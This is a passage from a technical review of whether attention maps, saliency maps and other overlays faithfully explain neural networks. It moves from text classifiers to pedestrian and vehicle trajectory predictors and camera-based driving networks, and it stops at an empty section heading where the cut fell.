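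The network gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map highlighted the word "waste". An alternative set of weights highlighted "was" instead and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, the search often found alternatives close to the 0.69 limit. The main exception was discharge summaries that the network classified as showing diabetes. Those predictions probably depend on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words.

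### Deleting inputs in order of attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test, which was whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever earlier layers had mixed into those inputs. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and reran the remaining layers, the same kind of deletion as in the earlier example with neighbours A, B and C. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes per dataset.

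Deleting the input with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than deleting a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But the two deletions often had almost the same effect even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In recurrent networks with attention over sentences, neither deleting the top sentence nor deleting a random one changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 per cent of documents. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because several sentences can each provide evidence for the same class, such as showing that a question is about sport.

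They then deleted inputs in order from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each input's attention weight needed fewer still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention was generally as good as gradients or better. Like Jain and Wallace's results, this suggests that attention is a better guide when the network has not yet mixed its inputs.

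### What survived the reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with all its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text. When 179 weights feed into one probability, other combinations unsurprisingly give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one.

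Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the binary classification tasks. In one, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrained the network. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. Learning the weights had barely helped there, so they dropped those datasets from the dispute. In another test, they retrained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much attention normally varies. It varied little for short film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different alternative weights found for those patients less impressive.

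Next they trained a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and they supplied its attention weights from outside. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help another network.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
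| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights helped on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. But that doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own output depended on those words, as faithfulness requires.

The adversary in the last column comes from their fourth test. Instead of altering weights one text at a time, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network $a$ to match the predictions of the original network $b$ while using different attention, with the loss

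$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

TVD is the difference in predictions from the earlier constraint, KL is another measure of distance between sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Networks trained this way reached average JSDs of 0.41 to 0.51 across the four tasks, with F1 scores about as good as the original's. Their attention weights were closer to the original's than Jain and Wallace's alternatives were, and on three of the four tasks adversarial weights were poor guides for the simple network. But those weights came from more extreme adversaries, with JSDs of about 0.58 to 0.65, so the result is weaker evidence about the milder ones.

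Jain and Wallace's finding that attention in recurrent networks correlates weakly with gradients and the effects of deleting inputs therefore still holds. Their finding that very different weights can support the same predictions holds in a weaker form. Their broad conclusion that standard attention provides no meaningful explanation does not follow from the alternative weights. An adversarial network is a different network, and its weights are evidence against the original's only if models that make the same predictions reach them in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified.

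### Randomising the network behind a saliency map

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map meant to explain a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. The networks included Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and smaller classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing.

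Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a version of gradient saliency that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model.

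With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between image and baseline, which contains the picture whatever the network has learned.

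Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already raised this problem in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop version of the work. They helped invent integrated gradients, so they weren't neutral, but their arithmetic is easy to check. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives those pixels a score of exactly zero for any network, which pushes the correlation of absolute scores towards 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers would give.

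### Criticism and repair of the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed some failures to the choice of images. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, even an untrained network's map may highlight it. They therefore put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from only one of the two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so the method passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

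Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, gave two reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. First, a map of pure noise changes completely every time, so a useless map can get the best score. Second, randomising the later layers often leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should stay similar too. When they randomised one late layer of an image classifier, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals because residual connections carried information past that layer. They also tested the methods by blurring the image regions that each map ranked highest and measuring the fall in the network's output. On this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation beat plain and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues recommend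 randomisation only as a yes-or-no check.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two fixes. One averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

The choice of similarity measure remains a problem because it can reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the map built into an image classifier. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, which looks like a clear failure. But the highest-scoring tenths of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, so the map appears to pass by that measure.

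### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but they expect less of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool", citing Binder and colleagues' criticisms.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes attention's explanatory role as contested and notes that most of the evidence came from text classifiers. It tests models that generate text by moving 16 to 24 per cent of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models told not to use a particular word. The forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied,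 too similar to tell failure from success.

Other recent work uses attention maps to suggest what matters and interventions to check it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues for this combination. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case, cites both sides of the 2019 dispute and then deletes the sentences that receive the most attention to see whether the prediction changes.

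### What carries over to traffic

The van at the junction has only four neighbours to attend to, compared with 179 words in a text. Because the four weights add up to 1, only three can vary freely, and three numbers usually cannot reproduce dozens of path coordinates exactly. Very different weights should therefore produce the same output less often than in Jain and Wallace's experiments, at least when a network attends only to a few agents. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed something similar in text, where shuffled weights preserved predictions less well on the most open-ended question-answering task. Modern predictors attend to many lane segments through several heads and layers, which restores much of the freedom to change the weights without changing the output.

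Attention can be unreliable even with few inputs, however. The Amazon reviews in Serrano and Smith's experiments averaged only about four sentences, yet deleting the sentence with the most attention seldom changed the predicted class. Small scenes also make rank correlations coarse. Four neighbours form six pairs, so τ can only change in steps of a third, and a random ranking matches perfectly in one scene out of 24 on average. A traffic study therefore needs many scenes to draw conclusions from such correlations.

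The effect of the encoder probably carries over to trajectory predictors. A predictor that encodes each agent's history separately and then applies one attention layer resembles the simple text models, where attention did fairly well. A predictor with several rounds of attention between agents is closer to the BiLSTM. Only experiments on predictors can confirm this analogy.

Decision flips cannot be used to test trajectory predictors, because a predicted path has no class to flip. Deleting part of the input can lower a text classifier's confidence from 95 to 60 per cent without changing its answer, but almost any deletion moves a predicted path by at least a few millimetres. Researchers therefore have to measure how far the path moves and decide how large a shift matters. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did this for the planner PlanT 2.0, removing one object at a time.

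The measurement is harder when the network predicts several futures. Deleting the pedestrian might leave all six of the van's paths unchanged but raise the probability of driving straight over the crossing from 0.1 to 0.6. Comparing only the paths would then show no effect. A deletion could also make the network output the same six paths in a different order, and comparing the two lists in order would then show a change of many metres. The attention map has a similar problem when each path has its own query, since averaging over queries can hide that the pedestrian matters for going straight but not for turning left.

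The randomisation test applies most directly to planners that use camera images. For models that take lists of agents as input, results on text are a better guide. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that integrated gradients still showed the outline of an image after randomisation, but that the scores for BERT changed almost completely. They sum a word's scores over the many numbers that represent it, so positive and negative scores cancel. Summing absolute scores for each agent removes that cancellation. If positions are in metres from the van and the baseline is zero, a cyclist 50 metres away could then score higher than a pedestrian 5 metres away, even in an untrained network, because the cyclist's coordinates are larger.

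In this test, randomising every layer after the first makes the van's predicted paths meaningless but leaves the first-layer attention map unchanged, because the network computes that layer's attention weights before the later layers run. The map shows how the first layer combined its inputs, but not what the rest of the network did with them.

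## What reading overlays by eye and comparing them with people can show

People usually argue that an overlay explains a trajectory predictor by showing a few traffic scenes in which the strongest colour falls on the car, pedestrian or lane that a person would pick as important. Such scenes show that the overlay matches human judgement (plausibility), but not that it reflects what the predictor uses (faithfulness).

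### Attention where a driver would look

In *Lane-Attention*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a vehicle predictor that gives every nearby lane an attention weight and combines the lanes' representations in those proportions. They plotted the weights over time in six driving situations. Where the road forked, the weight gradually moved to the lane the driver went on to follow. It spread over several lanes on straight roads and settled on the edge lane in curves, which they found "quite similar to what a human driver would do". They concluded that the model had learned to infer drivers' intentions.

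Weight that follows a vehicle into its new lane may reflect little more than the vehicle's position. In the network's equations, a lane's weight depends only on where the vehicle is, and has been, relative to the lanes. The shape of the lane further ahead enters the value vector but not the matching score. Whatever the network has learned, two branches of a fork therefore get equal weights while they still coincide, even if the predicted path already favours one. A version that used only the nearest lane, with no attention weights, was nearly as accurate, with an ADE of 0.94 metres over three seconds against 0.90.

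*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) describes a vehicle predictor that uses one set of attention weights to cover the road and the other agents together. It divides the surroundings into a grid of 28 by 28 cells, and each cell combines map features with the motion of any agent there. Each of the 16 attention heads produces its own path, so every path has its own attention map. The paper shows these attention maps for two scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore. The ones for driving straight on gave more weight to the road ahead and the leading vehicles. One for a left turn gave more weight to oncoming vehicles that were turning right, and others for turns gave more weight to pedestrians standing on both sides of a crossing.

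Messaoud and colleagues also averaged the maps over the whole test set for four manoeuvres and found the same tendencies. These averages are stronger evidence than two scenes because nobody picked the samples. But a cell's weight doesn't distinguish attention to a pedestrian from attention to the crossing underneath, since the cell contains both. A sensible-looking map also accompanied a bad prediction in one case, where the map highlighted the pedestrians at the crossing but the predicted right-turn path didn't follow the direction of traffic.

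*Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (Demmler, Tamke and colleagues, 2024) shows a scene much like the van's. A car is waiting while two pedestrians cross in front of it. The network's most probable path has the car wait a little longer and then accelerate slowly, which is what happened. The highest attention weight is on the slower pedestrian, who is directly in the car's path and will clear it last. Demmler and colleagues take this as a sign that the prediction depends partly on the pedestrian. It may well, but the network also received five seconds of the car's own motion, and it could predict a slow start for a waiting car without using the pedestrians.

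*GContextFormer*'s claim that the weights in its maps show which neighbour "drove the prediction" rests on one highway-ramp scene with five neighbours. In one map, the car directly ahead ranks first and a faster car overtaking on the left ranks second, which *GContextFormer* explains by the need to monitor it. A car merging into the target's lane from behind ranks last, though plenty of drivers would keep an eye on it. In a map from a later stage of the network, the overtaking car and the merging car both have weights close to zero. *GContextFormer* explains this by saying that the network has rightly filtered out vehicles that don't constrain the target's path. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but if a high weight and a near-zero weight on the overtaking car both count as sensible, hardly any weight on that car could have counted against the map.

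*Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) interprets a similar scene more carefully. The weight on one neighbour rises in the last of three layers, and the paper describes the closeness of the two vehicles' predicted goals as a "possible explanation".

Choosing which overlays to show can also make a map look better than it is. If the van has four neighbours, a random map gives the pedestrian the highest weight in a quarter of scenes, so someone looking through 20 such scenes would find about five that look right. Counting matches over a whole dataset and comparing them with chance, as *HUMOF* did for human motion, avoids this problem.

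### Relevance scores for pedestrians

Researchers judge other kinds of overlay by eye too. Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to networks that predict pedestrians. Earlier work had mostly used the method on classifiers, where it distributes the score of one class over the inputs. A pedestrian predictor instead outputs the next velocity, which has two components, $v_x$ and $v_y$. Kothari and colleagues propagated each component back to the inputs and added the two relevance scores for each input $j$:

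$$R_j=R_j^{(v_x)}+R_j^{(v_y)},\qquad \sum_j R_j\approx v_x+v_y .$$

The inputs are the pedestrian's own past velocities and a grid of the surroundings, so each neighbour gets a score through its grid cell.

The second formula follows from the method's rule that the total stays constant from layer to layer. Its weakness is that the map depends partly on how the programmer oriented the axes. For someone walking at 1 metre per second along one axis and −1 along the other, the scores add up to roughly zero, but reversing the second axis would make them add up to 2. A neighbour who contributes +0.3 to one component and −0.3 to the other gets a score of zero despite affecting both.

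Kothari and colleagues compared two networks. In D-Grid, their own design, each grid cell holds a neighbour's velocity relative to the target pedestrian. In S-Grid, an older design, each cell holds a learned summary of the neighbour's past motion. In the first of two real scenes they show, neighbour N1 is close, while N2 is further away but on course for a collision. D-Grid's relevance shifts to N2, and its predicted path avoids N2 by staying closer to N1. S-Grid's relevance stays on N1, which they call undesirable. In the second scene, D-Grid's relevance moves from one possible collision to the next, whereas S-Grid's predicted path cuts between two people, which they say is not expected in human crowds.

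They judged these maps against human intuition and concluded that D-Grid met that standard. The collision figures offer some support. On real scenes chosen for their interactions, D-Grid's forecasts contained collisions in 5.4 per cent of cases and S-Grid's in 6.7 per cent, although S-Grid had the slightly lower ADE (0.53 metres against 0.56). But these figures compare the networks' forecasts and don't test whether the relevance scores are right. Deleting N2 from the first scene and running D-Grid again would have shown whether N2 caused the detour.

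### Attention trained on human gaze

Instead of judging finished maps, people can supply the target for the weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AVGCN*, asked participants to steer a virtual pedestrian through recorded crowds, seen from above, and tracked their gaze. Pedestrians near the points where a participant looked within a window of 0.2 seconds got high target weights. Liu and colleagues then trained an attention network with the loss

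$$L=\lVert s-\hat s\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(a\,\|\,a_{\text{gaze}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the pedestrian's next position and velocity, $\hat s$ is the prediction, $a$ is the network's weights and $a_{\text{gaze}}$ the target weights. They set $\beta$ to 0.5. A separate trajectory predictor uses the resulting weights to combine information about neighbours.

In both of Liu and colleagues' example scenes, the largest weights fall on the people the participant was looking at. In one scene, those people are walking close behind the virtual pedestrian. Liu and colleagues also added a filter that keeps only neighbours within a 120-degree field of view in front, because real pedestrians can't see the crowd from above. In this scene, the filter would presumably discard the people who were important according to the gaze data.

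Gaze improved average accuracy across five pedestrian datasets, reducing the error for the next step from 0.092 to 0.085, though one dataset got slightly worse. Adding the gaze-trained weights to a predictor that already had the field-of-view filter cut its ADE from 0.454 to 0.416 metres. The weights therefore contain useful information, and because the predictor multiplies by them, they affect its paths in general. But the weights were trained to agree with gaze, so their agreement is not evidence that a particular path depends on the person the participant watched.

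*CAMAL* (2026), which trains the attention of image models to match marked regions, notes that recent work on supervised attention had not measured faithfulness. It deletes and inserts pixels in order of attention and finds that its training makes attention more faithful than an earlier method did. Supervision can therefore help, but showing this required a deletion test. Researchers have also compared overlays with human labels of causal agents and, for the planner PlanT, with annotators' ratings of objects. Even high agreement with these labels and ratings would not show that the overlays are faithful to the model.

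### Three kinds of explanation for one network

In *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2022), Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues went further than most by applying three methods to the same vehicle predictor. Their network represents a nuScenes scene as a graph, with vehicles, pedestrians and lane segments as nodes and possible interactions as connections between them. The first method displays the attention weights of those connections.

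The second, GNNExplainer, searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It learns a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each connection by minimising

$$d\left(\hat y,\hat y_M\right)+\alpha_1\lVert M\rVert_1+\alpha_2 H(M),$$

plus similar terms for the nodes' features. Here $d$ is the distance between the original path $\hat y$ and the path $\hat y_M$ predicted with the mask. The second term rewards masks that keep few connections, and the third, an entropy, pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

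In a busy city-centre scene, the two methods highlighted similar interactions. GNNExplainer can also explain each predicted path separately. At a T-junction, it assigned the most importance to the pedestrians crossing the road when the predicted path turned right, and more importance to the surrounding cars when the path went straight. An attention map that a network computes once for all its paths could not show that difference.

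Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also tested both methods by removing connections. Removing those with an importance of at least 0.8 changed the most probable path in 57 per cent of cases for attention and 47 per cent for GNNExplainer. Attention had marked 36 per cent of the features as important and GNNExplainer 19 per cent, so attention may have scored higher only because more of the graph was removed. When they instead kept only the important connections, the prediction changed in 96 per cent of cases for attention and 97 per cent for GNNExplainer. A good explanation would score near zero on this second test.

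Those last figures are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem, because the formula counts a prediction as either identical or changed, which suits classes better than paths, as the previous section explained. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also compare the two methods only with each other, so it is unclear how often removing random connections would have changed the path. Still, the scores give no good reason to trust either map, and neither does the agreement between the maps, since both could miss the same thing.

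The third method, editing the scene and running the network again, gives more direct evidence. In one scene, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues rerouted a cyclist across the target vehicle's path and removed the car in front. In eight of the ten predicted paths the target then slowed sharply, and in the other two it turned right. In another scene, they placed a stationary vehicle ahead of the target, and most of the predicted paths turned right instead of going straight, although two improbable ones left the road. These scenes were also selected, but the changes in the paths result from the edits, so they show the network's sensitivity without requiring readers to infer it from an overlay's colours.

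### The same picture from a network that ignores its neighbours

As noted earlier, an overlay can show the pedestrian in bright red even if the van's predicted path depends only on its own braking. Ordinary training can produce a milder mismatch. The network learns to give weight to nearby pedestrians because this improves the forecast in some training scenes, and it then does so in scenes where they don't affect the predicted path.

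Networks that generate video provide a real example. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) examined attention heads whose maps trace the path of a moving object. Switching off some heads changed the object's size but hardly affected its motion. The paper found some connection between a clear pattern and control of the motion, but concluded that a head with a clear pattern may not control the motion.

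An accurate path is not much evidence that a predictor used the neighbours either, because predictors lose surprisingly little accuracy without them.

| Study | Information left out | Error measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kothari and colleagues | All neighbours (separately trained network) | ADE | 0.56 m | 0.60 m |
| Demmler and colleagues | Direct links between agents (retrained network) | brier-minFDE | 2.23 | 2.27 |
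| Carrasco Limeros and colleagues | All other agents (same network) | minADE, 5 paths | 1.27 m | 1.38 m |
| Carrasco Limeros and colleagues | All lanes (same network) | minADE, 5 paths | 1.27 m | 2.72 m |
| Pan and colleagues | All lanes (separately trained network) | ADE | 0.90 m | 1.33 m |

The row for Kothari and colleagues uses D-Grid. Brier-minFDE is the distance between the best path's endpoint and the true one, plus a penalty if the network gave that path a low probability. These vehicle predictors clearly use the lanes, so a map that highlights a lane is more likely to show what they use than one that highlights a neighbour. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that a vehicle's past motion and the road are enough to infer most paths, and that the data contain too few scenes where interactions are crucial.

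The table does not show that predictors ignore neighbours altogether. Averages can hide the few junctions where a pedestrian determines what happens, and a predictor's output can change without changing its error. In Demmler and colleagues' network, agents can still influence one another through the lane segments they share. When Kothari and colleagues compared D-Grid with a network that received no information about neighbours, 5.4 per cent of D-Grid's forecasts contained collisions, against 13.6 per cent of the other network's, so neighbours must affect the paths D-Grid predicts.

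A predictor also doesn't need attention weights to use information about neighbours. Kothari and colleagues tested a simpler method that joins the representations of the four nearest neighbours end to end. On real scenes, it was only slightly worse than attention, with an ADE of 0.58 metres against 0.56 and collisions in 7.6 per cent of forecasts against 6.9. On simulated crowds, it was better on both measures, with a collision rate of 1.3 per cent against 8.1. Later layers can evidently do much of whatever selection among neighbours the task requires, and an attention map doesn't show what those layers do.

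### Where inspection helps

Looking at overlays is still worthwhile, mainly because it takes little effort and can reveal gross errors. If the strongest colour falls on an empty field, or on the mirror image of a car's true position, the software has probably misaligned the map and the agents. Very low weights can also be more informative than high ones. By the deletion formula given earlier, removing a neighbour with a weight of 0.01 shifts a head's output by only about 1 per cent of the distance between that output and the neighbour's value vector. If the pedestrian at the crossing has such low weights in every head and layer, an engineer has good reason to suspect that the predictor makes little use of the pedestrian. This inference requires that the value vectors are not unusually long and that other agents' representations don't carry the same information.

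Planner research in 2026 still relies on inspecting maps by eye, but the claims are worded more carefully. *TuringPAI* (2026) shows integrated-gradients maps for a planned path across seven camera views in two left-turn scenes. One of its two networks has extra attribution around a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left, which "may indicate an additional visual cue". *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) calls its selected attention maps "spatial reading patterns rather than causal contributions".

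Inspecting an overlay is most useful when it shows something surprising, because the surprise can suggest a specific hypothesis to test. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues noticed strong attention on pedestrians on the pavement who were not involved in the traffic. Their graph describes lanes only by their centrelines, so they suspected that the network was using these pedestrians to locate the edge of the road. If they are right, deleting the pedestrians from the input should make some predicted paths drift towards the kerb, and retraining the network with road edges as an input should reduce that effect.

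## Masking and altering the camera image in driving networks

Researchers first used interventions to test driving overlays in 2017, on networks that turn camera images into a steering command. Most of the networks in these tests are planners, which control their own vehicle, and none of the tests examines forecasts of other road users' paths.

### Masking what the attention map highlights

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict steering from a single front camera. Five convolutional layers turn each 80-by-160-pixel image into a 10-by-20 grid, and softmax gives each of the 200 positions an attention weight. The network multiplies each position's features by its weight before the later layers compute the steering. Attention reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the Comma.ai dataset, the average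 error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 to 2.58 degrees in two similar networks without it.

Kim and Canny did not expect every highlighted region to affect the steering. In their view, attention has to pass on anything that might matter and leave the verdict to later layers. Their network attends to trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs often appear, for example. They therefore filtered the map:

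1. They enlarged the attention map to the size of the image, smoothed it and drew 500 random points from it, with more points where attention was higher.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped points that were close together in the image and in time into "blobs", and discarded isolated points.
3. They drew a convex outline around each blob and set every pixel inside it to zero, which makes it black.
4. They ran the network again, kept the blobs whose masking affected the prediction and deleted the others from the map.

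The data came from about 16 hours of driving, seven from Comma.ai, eight from Udacity and one from a Hyundai research centre. Masking had no effect for 62 per cent of the blobs highlighted by the attention map in the Comma.ai data and 58 per cent in the Hyundai data.

The exact share depends on what counts as an effect, and Kim and Canny give no threshold. Their introduction describes measuring the change in the network's output after setting attention weights to zero, but their method section describes measuring the loss of accuracy after blackening pixels. These can disagree, because the output can change while the accuracy stays the same. Masking one blob at a time can also miss redundant features. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car centred, masking only one changes nothing, so the filter would delete both.

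Kim and Canny never masked the regions with little attention, so their filter can only remove regions from the map. Regions with little attention can still affect the steering, because softmax weights are never exactly zero and the network starts each clip from an unweighted average of all 200 positions in the first frame. Each position also covers more of the image than the map suggests. With this network's filter sizes, the features at one position can depend on a patch 61 pixels wide, more than a third of the image's width.

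### Shifting the salient pixels in PilotNet

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, studied PilotNet, a network from the chip maker NVIDIA with the same arrangement of five convolutional layers. Three more layers then compute the steering. PilotNet has no attention weights, so Bojarski and colleagues built a saliency map from its activations. They averaged the activations of each convolutional layer at every location and combined the averages from the top layer down:

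$$m_\ell=\bar a_\ell\odot U(m_{\ell+1}).$$

Here $\bar a_\ell$ is the average for layer $\ell$, $U$ enlarges the map from the layer above to the same size, and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps location by location. A part of the image therefore scores highly only if all five layers are active there. In the paper's examples, the maps highlight lane lines, the bases of cars and the grass at the road's edge, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line.

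This calculation never uses the three layers that compute the steering. Replacing their weights with random numbers would leave the map unchanged, so the map alone cannot show that the highlighted objects influence the steering.

To test whether saliency maps show what a driving network uses, Bojarski and colleagues selected all pixels above a saliency threshold and extended the selection by 30 pixels. They then shifted either this salient region, the background, or the whole image sideways, and measured the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the salient region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

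This is a good test because shifting the whole image gives a baseline for how strongly PilotNet responds. The salient part accounts for most of that response. PilotNet had to learn to respond to sideways shifts, because its training data included simulated off-centre views, each paired with a steering command that would bring the car back. Shifting also keeps real pixels in the image, whereas Kim and Canny's masks put black shapes on the road.

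The result is weaker evidence about what PilotNet uses. Extending the selection by 30 pixels roughly matches the 61-pixel patches, but it turns one salient pixel into an area up to 61 pixels across in an image only 66 pixels high, so the "salient" part contains plenty of background. Bojarski and colleagues did not shift a random selection of the same size for comparison. Moving plain tarmac or sky also changes few pixel values, so the background shift may have been the smaller alteration whatever the network uses, and a selection made by an edge detector might have passed the same test.

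The PilotNet researchers moved all the salient objects together. Their test supports the claim that lane lines, cars and bushes jointly determine most of the steering, but not their more specific conclusion that PilotNet has learned to use bushes along the road. Testing that conclusion would require moving the bushes alone.

### Removing and inverting attention in an accident predictor

Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *DRIVE*, intervened on the attention map itself. Their network receives dashcam video and outputs, for each frame, the probability that an accident is coming. It also predicts where a driver will look next. The attention map $S$ gives each location a value between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies its image features by these values. It combines a map of the full frame with a map of the same frame blurred away from the predicted point of gaze:

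$$S=(1-\rho)\,S_{\text{full}}+\rho\,S_{\text{gaze}},\qquad \rho=\min(m,\text{accident probability}).$$

As the predicted risk rises, the gaze-centred map gets more influence, up to a limit $m$.

After training, Bao and colleagues replaced $S$ with 1 everywhere, which removes attention, or with $1-S$, which inverts it. Both changes reduced the share of accidents the network detected and the quality of its frame-by-frame scores. The researchers take this as evidence of a causal relation between attention and anticipation.

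The predictions depend on the attention map as a whole, which is expected because the network multiplies its features by the map. However, the rest of the network had only ever received features weighted by such maps, so any unfamiliar weighting might have made the predictions worse. A map from a different video would have been a better comparison, because it would look normal but highlight the wrong places. The test also replaces the whole map at once, so it cannot show whether a particular highlighted car raised the accident probability.

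Human-looking attention was not what made the network accurate. Bao and colleagues had trained the module that produces the maps on records of where people looked in accident videos. When they raised $m$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the correlation between the maps and human gaze fell from 0.33 to 0.23, but the AUC, a measure of how well the network recognises coming accidents, rose from 0.659 to 0.726. (At $m=1$, both were lower than at 0.8.)

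### Changing objects instead of pixels

Even a correct saliency map doesn't show which features of a region mattered. If a map highlights the car ahead, the network may be responding to its brake lights, its distance or both. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism and proposes realistic counterfactual images instead. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes earlier work that looked for objects whose removal changes a driving decision from "Stop" to "Go". OCTET can also move objects, add them or change their appearance.

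The network under study, $M$, is a classifier that judges from one photograph whether the car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. OCTET rebuilds the photograph with an image generator $G$ that represents a street scene as 40 blobs (unrelated to Kim and Canny's), which roughly correspond to objects. Each blob $k$ has a position, size and angle, $\phi_k$, and an appearance, $\psi_k$. OCTET then searches for small changes that turn the decision into a chosen alternative $y$:

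$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\;L\big(M(G(\phi,\psi)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{40}\left(\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^{q}\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^{q}\rVert_1\right).$$

The first term is low when the classifier outputs $y$. The second penalises differences from the original blobs, marked $q$, and favours changing a few objects over changing all of them slightly.

With settings that allow larger changes, OCTET could flip nearly every decision. Its images show that the classifier uses both the distance to the car ahead and its brake lights. A user can also restrict the search to particular objects. In one scene, switching on the brake lights of a different vehicle was enough to produce "Stop". Zemni and colleagues had not expected this and thought it worth investigating.

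They also tested whether people learn from such images. They deliberately trained a flawed "turn right" classifier whose answer could also be affected by cars on the left. Twenty participants saw example decisions with counterfactual images, and another 20 saw the decisions alone. The first group then correctly predicted 70 per cent of the classifier's answers to new photographs, and the second group 52.5 per cent. When asked to describe the classifier, 65 per cent of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second did. Neither group saw saliency maps, so the study doesn't show that counterfactual images work better than they do.

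OCTET avoids black patches, but its generator only approximates the original photograph, and the search for a change that flips the answer may exploit the generator's errors. A flip also shows only that one change is sufficient, and other changes might have worked just as well. The method needs a decision to flip, so using it on a planned path would require someone to define a target, such as a path that stops before the crossing.

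### Masking tests of planners in 2026

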